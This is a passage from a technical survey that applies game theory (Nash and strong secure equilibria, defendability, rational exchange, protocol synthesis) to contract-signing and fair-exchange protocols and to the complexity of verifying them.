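- (Stop, Stop) is an equilibrium. Alice would fall to 0 by signing, and Bob's choice makes no difference if she sends nothing.

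The only equilibrium is fair, since neither side gets anything, but it is not effective.

With a third party that collects both signatures before forwarding them, nobody can end up with 3 or 0.

| With a third party | Bob stops | Bob signs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice signs | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

(Sign, Sign) is now an equilibrium, because a signer who stops instead gets 1 rather than 2. (Stop, Stop) is also an equilibrium, because if Bob stops, Alice gets 1 whether she signs or stops. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the party who stopped would gain by signing. Melissen lists only (Sign, Sign) and concludes that the protocol is effective under Nash equilibrium. When both equilibria are counted, the protocol is fair but not effective.

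If both signers prefer to have no contract, neither game has an equilibrium that completes the exchange, which is hardly a fault in the protocol. In this case, each signer's payoff is 2 for no exchange and 1 for a completed exchange.

### Other ideas of rational play

A strategy is undominated if no other strategy does at least as well against every strategy of the other party and better against at least one. In the naive protocol, stopping dominates signing for Bob, because it gives him the same payoff if Alice stops and a higher one if she signs. For Alice, signing is better if Bob signs and worse if he stops, so neither strategy dominates. Undominated play therefore includes (Sign, Stop), in which Alice signs and Bob keeps her signature without giving his. In the protocol with a third party, signing dominates stopping for both.

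One can also select the profile with the largest total payoff, which suits players who care about each other's results.

| Solution concept | Naive protocol | With a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | (Stop, Stop): fair, not effective | (Stop, Stop), (Sign, Sign): fair, not effective |
| Undominated strategies | (Stop, Stop), (Sign, Stop): not fair, not effective | (Sign, Sign): fair and effective |
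| Largest total payoff | (Sign, Sign): fair and effective | (Sign, Sign): fair and effective |

Jamroga and colleagues use an equilibrium notion by Halpern and Rong for players who will take a risk to get a better result. This notion also selects (Sign, Sign) in the naive protocol.

The choice of solution concept is partly an assumption about what the players know. Melissen points out that players need some communication to settle on one of several Nash equilibria, and that each must know something about the other's payoffs. A player can find an undominated strategy alone. If the third party also requires the signers' bits to match, signing with 0 and signing with 1 are both undominated, so the bits may differ. The protocol is therefore no longer effective under undominated strategies, although the signers' preferences have not changed.

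### When the payoffs are unknown

An analyst rarely knows the payoffs of a protocol's users. Jamroga and colleagues write γ for the objective, the set of outcomes that the designer wants, and define four properties. For now, each strategy profile counts as a separate outcome.

- A protocol is correct for γ, given payoffs and a solution concept, if every selected profile lies in γ. If the concept selects nothing, every profile must lie in γ.
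- A protocol is valid for γ if it is correct for all possible payoffs.
- A player supports γ if they strictly prefer every outcome in γ to every outcome outside it.
- A set of players *D* defends γ if the protocol is correct for all payoffs under which the members of *D* support γ. Everyone else may want anything.

Validity is too strict a requirement, because under any solution concept that ignores the names of strategies, a protocol is valid only if every run meets the objective. The proof considers the case where every player's payoff is 0 in every profile. For any two profiles, renaming each player's strategies can turn one into the other, and because all payoffs are 0, the renaming leaves the game unchanged. The concept therefore selects both profiles or neither. Since this holds for every pair, it selects all profiles or none, and in both cases the definition requires all of them to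 lie in γ.

For Nash equilibrium, the proof does not need complete indifference, which may seem an unusual case. Following Melissen, we can take any run outside γ and give every party a payoff of 1 for that run and 0 for all others. No party gains by deviating, so the run is an equilibrium that fails the objective. An analysis based on incentives therefore has to assume something about them, much as the length of a secret-sharing protocol may have to depend on its participants' payoffs.

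Defendability assumes only that some participants want the protocol to work. It does not assume that they are honest, and a defender may break the rules. In the naive protocol with the payoffs above, the only unfair run gives Alice 0 and Bob 3, so Alice supports fairness and Bob does not.

Adding defenders never makes a protocol less secure, because it narrows the range of payoffs to consider. So if all the players together cannot defend the protocol's objective, no smaller group can. Jamroga and colleagues therefore define a protocol's game-theoretic security level as the collection of minimal sets of players that defend its objective.

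### When everybody wants the goal

Jamroga and colleagues prove that a protocol reaches its goal γ if all participants support it, provided that the solution concept always selects at least one strategy profile and never selects a profile when another is strictly better for everybody. With that support, every profile outside γ is worse for all players than every profile inside, so the concept never selects one outside γ.

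They list backward induction, which works out the best move at each point starting from the end of the game, among the concepts with this property. The naive protocol with selfish payoffs is a counterexample. Bob would stop at the last move, so Alice, foreseeing this, stops before him, and both get 1 although signing would have given both 2. The conclusion still holds for backward induction, at least in finite games where players move in turn and see every move, because players who all support γ never make a move that puts it out of reach.

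Nash equilibrium gives no such assurance, as the HiLo game shows.

| | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| s2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let γ contain only (s1, t1). Both players support γ, since each gets 100 from (s1, t1) and only 1 from (s2, t2). Yet (s2, t2) is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0. The ATL formula that the two players can reach the goal together is still true in this game. The same construction works for any single-profile objective in any game with at least two players who each have at least two strategies.

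Effectiveness with a third party is an objective of this kind. The pair that never signs is stuck at (Stop, Stop), just as the players in HiLo can be stuck at (s2, t2).

### Deviations and loops

Jamroga and colleagues prove a theorem, with two conditions, that characterizes which objectives all players together can defend under Nash equilibrium. It applies to finite games and to objectives that are neither impossible nor guaranteed.

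1. The deviation closure of γ contains every profile. The closure consists of γ and all profiles from which a single player can reach γ by changing strategy.
2. At least one profile in γ lies on no strategic knot. A knot is a series of one-player changes that stays inside γ and ends in a loop.

Condition 1 excludes bad equilibria. If one player can move from a bad profile into γ, that player gains by doing so, so the profile is not an equilibrium. But if two players must both move to reach γ, HiLo payoffs make the bad profile an equilibrium.

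Condition 2 ensures that some equilibrium exists. Players who all support γ may still prefer different profiles in γ. The following game, in which γ consists of the first two rows, is a smaller variant of an example by Jamroga and colleagues.

| | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| s2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| s3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both players support γ and condition 1 holds. But in every cell of the first two rows, one player would prefer to switch strategies, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The definition of correctness then requires every profile to lie in γ, and s3 violates this requirement. Yet s3 seems to pose little danger, because the row player would never choose it. The protocol fails only because the definition assumes that any outcome is possible in a game without equilibria.

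Signing with a third party fails condition 1 for effectiveness, since (Stop, Stop) is two changes away from (Sign, Sign). For fairness, Jamroga and colleagues take γ to be (Stop, Stop) and (Sign, Sign) and find both conditions satisfied. Each of the other two profiles is one change away from γ, and no single change links the two profiles in γ, so there is no knot. The result is right, but it doesn't need the theorem, because nothing changes hands in the other two profiles either, so every run is fair.

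The naive protocol is a better test because its only unfair profile is (Sign, Stop). Bob could make the outcome fair by signing, so condition 1 holds. The three fair profiles form a chain in which Bob can switch between (Stop, Stop) and (Stop, Sign), and Alice can switch between (Stop, Sign) and (Sign, Sign).

As the definition of a knot is written, any two profiles that differ in one player's choice form a knot, because that player can switch and switch back. All three fair profiles would then lie on knots, and the theorem would imply that Alice and Bob together cannot defend fairness, when in fact they can. Suppose both support fairness and improve their payoffs one move at a time, starting from (Stop, Stop). Neither ever moves to the unfair profile, and neither reverses a move that raised their own payoff, so play follows the chain to a fair equilibrium and stops there.

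The definition must therefore require that at least two players move in the loop, since a player moving alone cannot return to the starting point if every move raises their payoff. With this correction the proof works. If some part of γ leads into no such loop, improving moves there must end at an equilibrium. If every profile in γ leads into one, there are payoffs that keep the players moving forever.

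### Better equilibria and random choices

We might expect two players to choose another equilibrium if they know it would make them both better off. Optimal Nash equilibrium therefore keeps an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is strictly better for everyone. All players together can then defend γ whenever condition 2 holds. Condition 1 is no longer necessary, because every equilibrium outside γ is worse for everyone than the one inside.

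Under this concept, Alice and Bob together defend effectiveness in the protocol with a third party, and also in the naive protocol if both support it. Two people don't need a third party if each would rather complete the exchange than cheat. The selfish Bob, with his payoff of 3, doesn't have that preference.

Players may also randomize. The protocol is then correct only if γ contains every profile that has positive probability under some rational mixture. Jamroga and colleagues state that under Nash equilibrium, players who can randomize can defend only an objective that every profile meets.

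This is slightly too strong. If the objective is only that Alice signs, and she supports it, then signing is better for her than stopping, whatever Bob does, so she signs with certainty in every equilibrium. The proof assumes that each strategy of each player occurs somewhere in γ, which does not follow from condition 1. For two players, the defendable objectives are exactly those that restrict at most one player's actions.

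For optimal equilibria with random choices, two players can defend any objective that puts a separate constraint on each player, but they can also defend others, which Jamroga and colleagues' theorem wrongly rules out. Suppose Alice and Bob each pick a bit and the objective is that the bits match. This does not constrain each player separately, because the right bit for one depends on the other's choice. If both support matching, each of the two matches is an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which they randomize gives both players less than either match does, so it is not optimal. All optimal equilibria therefore meet the objective, so Alice and Bob can defend it.

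### The cost of checking

The difficulty of these checks depends on whether the input is a payoff table or a protocol. A player with twenty yes-or-no decisions in a protocol has over a million strategies, so the table can be exponentially larger than the protocol. If the payoffs are known and the solution concept and objective are easy to check, deciding correctness is P-complete in the size of the table and coNP-complete in the number of the protocol's transitions. A "no" answer to a coNP problem has a short proof, which here is a single rational profile that misses the objective.

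Validity and defendability are coNP-complete by either measure, but the hardness proof uses a solution concept built specifically to encode a logical formula. For concepts that ignore strategy names, validity only requires every run to meet the objective. Checking whether all players together defend γ under Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time, because it only requires examining single changes and searching for loops.

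### Several plans, one run

These theorems assume that every strategy profile gives a separate outcome, which is rarely true of protocols. If Alice stops at the start of the naive protocol, the run is the same whether or not Bob planned to sign. He can hardly prefer one of two identical runs, so payoffs should be assigned to runs rather than to strategy profiles.

The difference can decide who defends an objective. If Bob is indifferent between the two plans, Alice alone defends fairness in the naive protocol under Nash equilibrium, because she would leave the unfair run by stopping, and (Stop, Stop) is always an equilibrium. If Bob need not be indifferent, some payoffs make the two parties switch plans in a cycle through all four cells, so no equilibrium exists. By the definition, Alice then no longer defends fairness.

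In *On Defendability of Security Properties*, Jamroga and colleagues restate the characterization for this case, without proofs. They draw a graph whose points are outcomes, with a line between two outcomes if one player can get from one to the other by changing strategy. Their conditions for Nash equilibrium are that every outcome lies in γ or next to it, and that some connected part of γ contains no cycle.

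Signing with a third party is a counterexample to the theorem. Its two outcomes are "exchanged" and "nothing exchanged", and a line connects them because Alice can complete the exchange from (Stop, Sign) by signing. Both conditions hold for effectiveness, so the theorem implies that Alice and Bob together defend it. But (Stop, Stop) also leads to "nothing exchanged", and neither party can complete the exchange from there by changing strategy alone. A correct condition would have to cover every profile that leads to a bad outcome, because one of them may be an equilibrium even if another is not.

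### Who defends fairness in ASW

The paper then applies defendability to the ASW protocol. If the third party is reliable, Alice alone defends the objective that Bob never ends up as the only one with a contract, and Bob alone defends the same objective with the roles reversed. Jamroga and colleagues report that this holds under both Nash equilibrium and undominated strategies. Even selfish signers support these objectives, because each objective excludes only the result worth 0 to the signer who defends it.

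For both solution concepts, Jamroga and colleagues give the security level for fairness to both sides as {{Bob}, {third party}} if the third party may stop at any time. This means that either Bob or the third party alone is enough. Bob can send his signature as soon as he has Alice's, while Alice, they argue, cannot achieve fairness without help.

Their definition gives a different answer. Under Nash equilibrium, it is enough for Alice alone to want fairness, because she would rather not start than end up in an unfair run. The third party's wish for fairness is not enough by itself, because the other players may have any preferences, and Alice may not mind being cheated. In that case, she signs, Bob keeps her signature, and nobody calls the third party, so its wish has no effect.

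Under undominated strategies, Alice alone is no longer enough, since she may sign hoping for a reply. Bob alone isn't enough either, because Alice can use his commitment to get a replacement contract from the third party, which may then stop before it answers Bob.

Melissen also considers Aizatulin's contract-signing protocol, which randomizes to achieve balance. In it, the third party has a real choice, since it may accept or reject requests based on an early commitment. It can keep Alice from having an advantage over Bob by always rejecting her requests, and vice versa. To protect both signers, it can accept each request with probability ½, so that neither can count on its help.

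### Exchange without fairness

A decade earlier, Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun (2003), in *A Formal Model of Rational Exchange*, had included payoffs in a model of exchange protocols. They were interested in wireless networks whose devices relay one another's messages and may lack dependable access to a third party. Syverson's 1998 protocol uses no third party and is not fair, but self-interested participants supposedly have no reason to break it. Buttyán and his co-authors set out to define this property.

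In this model, each party gains *u*⁺ by getting the other's item and loses *u*⁻ by giving up its own, with *u*⁺ > *u*⁻ > 0. The four possible payoffs, from best to worst, are *u*⁺, *u*⁺ − *u*⁻, 0 and −*u*⁻. In each round, a party may wait, quit or send any message that fits the protocol and that it can construct. A protocol is rational if following it is a Nash equilibrium for the two parties and neither would prefer any other equilibrium. If the game includes the third party and the network, they behave as specified.

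Signing with a third party is rational in this sense, because both signers prefer (Sign, Sign) to (Stop, Stop). The same game is not effective under Nash equilibrium in the framework of Jamroga and colleagues, because one of its equilibria does not achieve the protocol's goal. Rationality requires only that honest play be an equilibrium and that both parties prefer it to every other equilibrium.

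Buttyán and colleagues prove that a fair protocol is rational if it is also effective, if gaining an item always means that the other party loses it, and if quitting at the start is safe. Following the protocol gives each party *u*⁺ − *u*⁻, so a party can do better only by getting the other's item while keeping its own. Fairness rules this out if the other party is honest. No other equilibrium can leave one party with both items, because the other party would have given up an item for nothing and would do better by quitting at the start.

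The converse fails, as Syverson's protocol shows. It has three steps.

1. Alice sends Bob her item, encrypted with a key *k*, together with a commitment to *k* that he can break after a certain time. She signs the message.
2. Bob sends Alice his item, with a signed copy of her message.
3. Alice sends Bob the key.

Alice's item must lose its value quickly, like a short-term investment tip. By the time Bob could break the commitment, the item is worthless to him, so he prefers to continue the protocol. If Alice encrypts garbage, Bob eventually finds out and has her signature as evidence. Under the model's assumptions, the penalty is much larger than the value of the items. The protocol is unfair because Alice can take Bob's item and withhold the key until her item is worthless.

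Alice is indifferent between sending the key and withholding it, because the model assumes that she loses the value of her item in step 1, even though Bob cannot read it yet. Honest play is still a Nash equilibrium, but withholding the key is also an undominated strategy, so Bob's security depends on which she chooses.

The protocol also needs a reliable network. If the network delays the key past Bob's time limit, he has given up his item for nothing and would have done better to quit. Buttyán and colleagues show that the protocol is no longer rational when such delays are possible, and leave open whether any rational exchange protocol can work on a network with unlimited delays.

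Jamroga and colleagues object that the definition relies on an equilibrium that is best for both parties. They see no clear reason why players who decide separately should converge on it, or why, in many protocols, they should play a Nash equilibrium at all. The objection is weak for the plain protocol with a third party, because signing is each player's only undominated strategy. It is stronger if the signers must also send matching bits, because two 0s and two 1s are then both best for both players, and neither player can tell from the payoffs which bit the other will choose.

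Research on rational exchange continued regardless. Alcaide Raya's thesis uses game theory to analyse and design such protocols, and argues that they are the only viable option in many networks without fixed infrastructure. Groce and Katz, whose work Jamroga and colleagues summarize, studied protocols in which the parties release their items gradually. They showed that fair exchange without a third party is possible among rational players who have a strict incentive to complete it.

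### What joining the framework to ATL would take

Jamroga and colleagues plan to combine their framework with ATL and similar logics, especially for solution concepts that these logics can express. Melissen also aims to verify protocols with existing tools.

Payoffs can enter a game structure as propositions on its end states, such as "Alice gets at least 2". ATL can then test one given profile. To check (Sign, Sign) in the naive protocol, one removes Bob's option to stop and asks whether

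⟨⟨Alice⟩⟩F (*Alice gets at least 3*)

is true. It is false, so Alice cannot improve on her 2. One then restores Bob's option, removes Alice's option to stop and asks the same question about Bob. Now the answer is yes, because he can stop and get 3, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

Correctness depends on all equilibria, so this test must be repeated for every strategy profile, which soon becomes impractical. Covering them all in a single formula requires a logic such as Strategy Logic.

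ATL helps when there is a single defender. If Alice supports an objective and has a strategy that ensures it whatever the others do, every Nash equilibrium satisfies the objective, because otherwise she would switch to that strategy. The analyst still has to show that an equilibrium exists, since a conflict among the other players could leave the game without one. This argument fails for two or more defenders, as HiLo shows.

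Defendability must also hold for every choice of payoffs. Whether fixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so the number of cases is finite. With two players, three outcomes give 169 combinations of rankings (13 per player, including ties), and four outcomes give 5,625. Protocols with many distinct runs would need conditions like those on closure and knots instead of a case-by-case search.

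The framework also assumes that players can carry out any of their plans in the payoff table. Melissen leaves imperfect information for later work. Under imperfect information, both equilibrium strategies and deviations would have to be uniform.

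## Three parties exchanging items without a trusted third party

Brice and colleagues consider three people, Alice, Bob and Charlie, who trade with one another forever and have nobody they all trust. Each has an endless supply of items for each of the other two, and any of them might help another to cheat. Peer-to-peer networks are similar, because users who need future exchanges have a reason to protect their reputation.

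### The threat to stop trading

Alice scams Bob if she sends him only finitely many items and receives at least one more than that from him. Without a trusted third party, no protocol can be fair in the classical sense, which would require protecting an honest Bob from this whatever the others did. If Alice and Bob trade directly, one of them must at some point send an item before receiving the other's, and the other can then keep it and stop. If they trade through Charlie, he can pass Bob's item to Alice and give Bob nothing. For the general claim, Brice and colleagues rely on a 1999 impossibility result by Pagnia and Gärtner.

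Suppose the three take turns as go-between. Alice and Bob trade through Charlie, then Bob and Charlie trade through Alice, then Charlie and Alice trade through Bob, and the cycle repeats. The go-between hands the items over only after collecting both. Nobody sends another item until they have received every item due to them.

Alice can now scam Bob only with Charlie's help. If Charlie helps, Bob never sends anything again. Alice gains an item, but Charlie gains nothing and loses all future trade with Bob, so a rational Charlie refuses. Bob is never owed more than one item, so at most one of the other two can scam him, and the other loses future trade with him without gaining an item.

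This argument depends on taking turns. If Bob instead hands over two items at once, giving Charlie the one for Alice and Alice the one for Charlie, they can swap the items and send him nothing. Both have then scammed Bob, and neither has a reason to regret it. To keep their model finite, Brice and colleagues assume that nobody starts a new round before receiving everything due from the last. That assumption alone does not prevent the double scam, because it happens within a single round.

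The trade must also have no last exchange. If Charlie and Alice were making the final trade, Bob, as go-between, would already have received everything he was owed and could help Charlie without losing anything. The argument also assumes that Alice cannot compensate Charlie in some other way for the trade he loses.

### Attacks by alliances

To state what protects Bob, Brice and colleagues define a protocol challenge, which describes the problem before anyone has proposed a protocol. It consists of

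- a set of agents,
- a set of possible behaviours for each agent,
- a wronging condition for each agent, which is the set of outcomes that the agent cannot accept,
- a correctness condition, which is the set of outcomes that achieve the purpose of the protocol and wrong nobody.

An outcome here is a profile, which consists of one behaviour for each agent. A protocol is a non-empty set of profiles, and each profile in it is an implementation. The definition uses a set because rules often leave agents some choice. In one example, Alice may wait between 1 and 7 time units before sending her item, and Bob may wait between 3 and 12. If every delivery takes at most 6 units, all implementations complete the exchange within 18 units.

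In the three-way trade, an agent is wronged if somebody scams them, or if they have scammed nobody and an item due to them never arrives.

An attack by an alliance is a profile in which

- everyone outside the alliance follows some implementation of the protocol,
- no member of the alliance is wronged,
- at least one agent outside it is wronged.

A protocol is safe if no alliance has an attack. This includes the empty alliance, so no party is wronged when everyone follows a safe protocol. A safe protocol solves the challenge if all its implementations also satisfy the correctness condition.

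When Charlie helps Alice to scam Bob, their plan is not an attack because it wrongs Charlie as well as Bob. The double scam wrongs only Bob, so it is an attack.

No safe protocol lets Alice and Bob complete a single swap without a third party. One of them can always take the other's item and send nothing, which is an attack by a coalition with one member.

### Strong secure equilibrium

Safety corresponds to strong secure equilibrium, a strategy profile from which no coalition has a harmful deviation. A coalition has a harmful deviation if its members can change their strategies so that each of them gets at least as much as before and somebody outside the coalition gets less.

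The notion combines two older ones. In Aumann's strong equilibrium, no coalition can gain by changing its strategies together. In a secure equilibrium, each player cares first about their own payoff and, between equally good options, prefers the one that is worse for others. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) treats this as a lexicographic order, which compares second entries only when the first are tied.

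Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński introduced secure equilibria for two players. According to *On (Subgame Perfect) Secure Equilibrium in Quantitative Reachability Games* (2012), they proved that every game in a large class of two-player games has a secure equilibrium with the best payoffs that any secure equilibrium gives. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (2014) studies whether secure equilibria exist in games with more than two players. Combining secure equilibria with coalitions is newer, and Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, knows of no earlier work that studied the combination in its own right.

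Honest play in Syverson's exchange protocol is a Nash equilibrium but not a secure equilibrium, because Alice can harm Bob by withholding the key without making herself worse off. Brice and colleagues call the model of Buttyán and his co-authors optimistic because it excludes deviations made purely out of spite.

A strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a deviation that helps the deviator and harms nobody does not violate the definition. This makes no difference for protocols, because each agent gets 0 if wronged and 1 otherwise, and the profiles of interest already give everyone 1.

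With these payoffs, Brice and colleagues prove that a protocol is safe exactly when each of its implementations is a strong secure equilibrium in which no party is wronged.

- Suppose the protocol is safe. The empty alliance has no attack, so every implementation gives everyone 1. If a coalition had a harmful deviation from some implementation, its members would still get 1 and somebody outside would drop to 0. The outsiders would still be following the protocol, so the deviation would be an attack, which is impossible.
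- Suppose every implementation is a strong secure equilibrium that gives everyone 1, and some alliance has an attack. The outsiders in the attack follow some implementation. If the alliance switches from that implementation to its part in the attack, its members keep their 1 and an outsider drops to 0. This is a harmful deviation, which is again impossible.

The wronging conditions fix the payoffs in advance, whereas defendability requires the goal to be met for every payoff under which the defenders support it.

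### The network as a player

Brice and colleagues model the communication network as an agent called the Infrastructure. No outcome harms it, so it can join any alliance and time every delivery to suit the attackers, but it must still deliver each message eventually.

A compliance hypothesis excludes runs in which a message never arrives, as the constraint in fair ATL does. For the exchange of evidence, it requires that every message sent is eventually delivered. An attack counts only if it satisfies the hypothesis, and a safe protocol must specify a compliant behaviour for the Infrastructure. Such a behaviour, for example relaying every message immediately, has to exist whatever the others do.

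The payoffs change accordingly.

| Run | Infrastructure | Wronged agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Some message never arrives | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the Infrastructure joins a coalition, it cannot suppress a message without losing. Otherwise, it follows the protocol and delivers every message.

The second row also gives 1 to everyone else, which rules out protocols that rely on the network to misbehave. A safe protocol may rely on an ordinary agent accepting being wronged in order to punish a cheat, but a network that delivers every message cannot punish anyone by dropping one. If a protocol required it to do so, the other agents could jointly provoke the punishment. They would all get 1 and the Infrastructure would get 0, so the profile would not be an equilibrium.

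### Hostile, trusted and self-sacrificing agents

The wronging conditions also determine which kinds of attacker the analysis covers. Brice explains that an agent who is never wronged will join any attack, which models complete hostility, while an agent who counts as wronged whenever anyone else is wronged will not join any, which models a trusted third party.

Attackers who sacrifice themselves for an accomplice are harder to represent. With four signers, Garay and MacKenzie's contract protocol allows P2 and P3 to cheat P1 in a way that leaves only the honest P4 with the contract. If signers are wronged when somebody else holds their signature and they have no contract, then P2 and P3 are wronged too, and their plan does not count as an attack. The ATL analysis counts the plan as an attack because it does not model what dishonest signers want.

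As a remedy, Brice and colleagues add a "ghost" to their model of Baum-Waidner and Waidner's contract protocol. The ghost's only action is to curse signers, and only a cursed signer can be wronged. The ghost has no interests, so it can join P2 and P3 and curse P1 alone. P1 is then the only signer who is wronged, so the plan is an attack. Giving the ghost a wronging condition can limit how many signers may sacrifice themselves.

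### Generating a protocol instead of checking one

Chatterjee and Raman applied secure equilibria to contract signing in 2010. Their synthesis method starts with participants who may send any message they can build, and searches for restrictions on their behaviour that meet everyone's objectives. Alice's objective is to get Bob's signature, or to get an abort token while Bob never gets her signature. Bob has a similar objective once he has received her first message. The third party must answer requests, treat both signers alike and never issue both a signature and an abort.

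They compared three ways to combine these objectives.

| Type of synthesis | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | All objectives are met when everyone follows the rules | Accepts flawed protocols |
| Strictly competitive | Each participant meets their objective whatever the others do | No solution |
| Assume-guarantee | Each participant meets their objective in every run where the others meet theirs, and all do when everyone follows the rules | Solutions free of attacks |

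Cooperative synthesis accepts a flawed protocol in which Bob can ask the third party for Alice's signature as soon as he has her first message. Alice has nothing from Bob at that point, so she cannot ask for his signature in return. Strictly competitive synthesis fails because it requires Bob to defend himself against Alice and the third party together, even when the third party gives up its own objective to help her.

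Assume-guarantee synthesis treats an attacker the same way a secure equilibrium does, and its solutions correspond to the secure equilibria of a three-player game on a graph. For these objectives, an algorithm can find the solutions in time quadratic in the size of the model.

In general, the assume-guarantee conditions do not rule out the case where Alice alone breaks the rules and defeats both Bob and the third party, because each victim's guarantee lapses when the other victim's objective fails. Chatterjee and Raman rule out this case for contract signing by proving that, in every solution, the signers cannot make the third party fail. Strong secure equilibrium rules it out for any game, since its definition forbids deviations that harm one or more outsiders.

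Synthesis can also show that no protocol of a given kind exists, whereas a model checker examines one protocol at a time. Chatterjee and Raman prove that neither competitive nor assume-guarantee synthesis succeeds without a third party. Once Alice and Bob have declared that they intend to sign, Alice can either stay silent, so that neither gets a signature, or sign, after which Bob can stop with his objective met and hers defeated.

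In the solutions that use a third party, the third party sends its first decision to both signers and never contradicts it. The Kremer-Markowitch protocol does this, so an algorithm could have generated it from the objectives. The protocol by Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie is not a solution, because its third party answers only the signer who asks. Suppose Bob gets Alice's signature directly from her and then stops responding, and the third party gives her a replacement for his signature. Both signers then have a contract, so the failure harms neither of them. It violates only the requirement that the third party issue both replacements or none.

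The verdicts depend on such details of the objectives. A variant that resembles the Zhou-Gollmann protocol, in which Alice cannot abort, is not a solution either, because she gets neither a signature nor an abort token if her first message never arrives. Under the wronging condition that Brice and colleagues use, however, she has lost nothing, because Bob has no evidence against her.

The analysis also produced a new protocol. In the Kremer-Markowitch design, Alice can abort if she changes her mind before signing, but Bob cannot withdraw after sending his commitment. Chatterjee and Raman let Bob request an abort too. The third party then contacts Alice, who can insist on the contract if she already holds his commitment. If she does not answer in time, the third party aborts the exchange for both.

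They prove that neither signer, nor both together, can attack this protocol, provided that the third party follows its rules and its channels have a known maximum delay. If the channels guaranteed only eventual delivery, Alice's answer could arrive late. The third party would then abort while her signature was still on its way to Bob, who would end up with the signature while she had only an abort token.

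### How the equilibrium relates to the ATL formulas

Brice and colleagues state without proof that the ATL conditions Kremer and Raskin checked on the Zhou-Gollmann protocol are logically equivalent to the protocol enforcing a strong secure equilibrium. One can test this claim in the case of fairness by writing out who is wronged. Here NRO is Bob's evidence of origin and NRR is Alice's evidence of receipt.

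- Alice is wronged if F NRO ∧ G ¬NRR is true of the run, meaning that Bob gets his evidence and she never gets hers.
- Bob is wronged if F NRR ∧ G ¬NRO is true.
- The third party is wronged if Alice or Bob is.

In a run that wrongs Alice, Bob has his evidence, so he is never wronged himself. He and the network can therefore take part in any attack on her, and the third party can take part in none. Safety for Alice means that if she and the third party follow the protocol and every message arrives eventually, NRR follows NRO in every run. In a model where those two have only the moves that the protocol prescribes, this is

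⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (NRO → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F NRR)

This formula is strong fairness. Kremer and Raskin's other definition, non-enforced fairness, is

¬⟨⟨Bob, channels⟩⟩F (NRO ∧ ¬⟨⟨honest Alice⟩⟩F NRR)

It agrees with strong fairness if the protocol leaves Alice and the third party no choices. "Alice can ensure NRR" then means the same as "NRR arrives in every run", and "Bob and the channels can force" means the same as "some run leads to".

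If the rules allow Alice to call the third party but do not require it, strong fairness fails while non-enforced fairness holds. The protocol is unsafe, because Bob can attack the implementation in which Alice never calls. The claimed equivalence thus holds for strong fairness, but for non-enforced fairness it holds only when the instructions are complete. It does not extend to timeliness, since a run in which Alice waits for ever and neither side has evidence is unfair to nobody.

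Because Bob is always free to attack Alice, the assumption that attackers are rational has no effect in this two-party case. It has one in the three-way trade. To exclude an attack by Alice and Charlie on Bob, one restricts Bob to the protocol's moves and checks

¬⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ (*Bob wronged* ∧ ¬*Alice wronged* ∧ ¬*Charlie wronged*)

Each proposition stands for a temporal condition on the whole run, so the formula belongs to ATL*, not ATL. Each coalition needs a separate check. Three agents can form six coalitions that exclude at least one agent, and seven agents (five signers, a third party and a network) can form 126.

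The equilibrium definition covers all possible coalitions, so the person writing the specification does not have to guess who might collude. They supply only a wronging condition for each agent and one correctness condition. Choosing the wronging conditions well is still difficult, as the example of the self-sacrificing signers shows.

### Checking a protocol and searching for one

The protocol to be checked takes the form of a Mealy machine, a finite device that reads the current state of the game, updates its memory and gives the next move. It may allow several moves, since a protocol can have many implementations. The algorithm combines the game graph with the machine and marks each transition that departs from the protocol. It then searches for two runs with these properties:

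- One run follows the protocol throughout.
- The other is the same up to some point and then departs from it.
- Everyone who departs does at least as well in the second run as in the first.
- Somebody else does worse.

Such a pair exists exactly when some implementation is not a strong secure equilibrium.

The computational complexity depends on how the model expresses the players' objectives. In a parity game, each state has a number for each player, and a player wins if the smallest of their numbers that recurs infinitely often is even. In the more general ω-regular games, each player has an automaton that accepts the runs that player wins. These automata can express every condition of linear temporal logic.

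| Question | Parity games | ω-regular games |
|---|---|---|
| Is this protocol safe, given as one machine? | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it safe, given as one machine per player? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a suitable equilibrium exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE problems need an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and EXPTIME problems need at most exponential time. For parity games and a single machine, Brice and colleagues bound the running time by a multiple of

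2²ⁿ · *n* · *k* · |*G*|² · |*M*|²

where *n* is the number of players, *k* the highest number on a state, |*G*| the size of the graph and |*M*| the size of the machine. With four players, as in the Zhou-Gollmann model, the exponential factor is only 256. In ω-regular games, checking also takes polynomial time for a fixed number of players, but the exponent grows with that number.

The graph is the bigger obstacle because each additional message can double the number of states. For Baum-Waidner and Waidner's protocol with three signers, Brice and colleagues' definition lists 108 possible actions, which allow more than 10³² combinations, including unreachable ones.

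The algorithm decides whether a safe protocol exists by solving an auxiliary game called the deviator game. Prover claims that there is an equilibrium with the required payoffs, and Challenger tries to refute this. At each state of the original game, Prover proposes the next move, and Challenger either accepts it or substitutes another. If Challenger substitutes a move, the player who controls that state joins a list of deviators.

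If nobody has deviated, Challenger wins when the run has the wrong payoffs or violates the correctness condition. If somebody has deviated, Challenger wins when every deviator gets at least their required payoff and some player gets less. Prover has a winning strategy exactly when the equilibrium exists, and that strategy contains the protocol and the replies to every deviation.

The deviator game is exponentially large because it has states for every possible list of deviators. But players are never removed from the list during play, so an algorithm for parity games can solve the part of the game for one list at a time, calling itself whenever a player is added. The recursion is never deeper than the number of players, so polynomial memory is enough.

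Brice points out that the correctness condition must stay separate from the players' objectives. For Nash equilibria, one could represent the condition as an imaginary player who wants the protocol to succeed. In this setting, any coalition that spoiled the exchange without harming a real participant would still harm the imaginary one, so the analysis would reject the protocol.

### What the players can see

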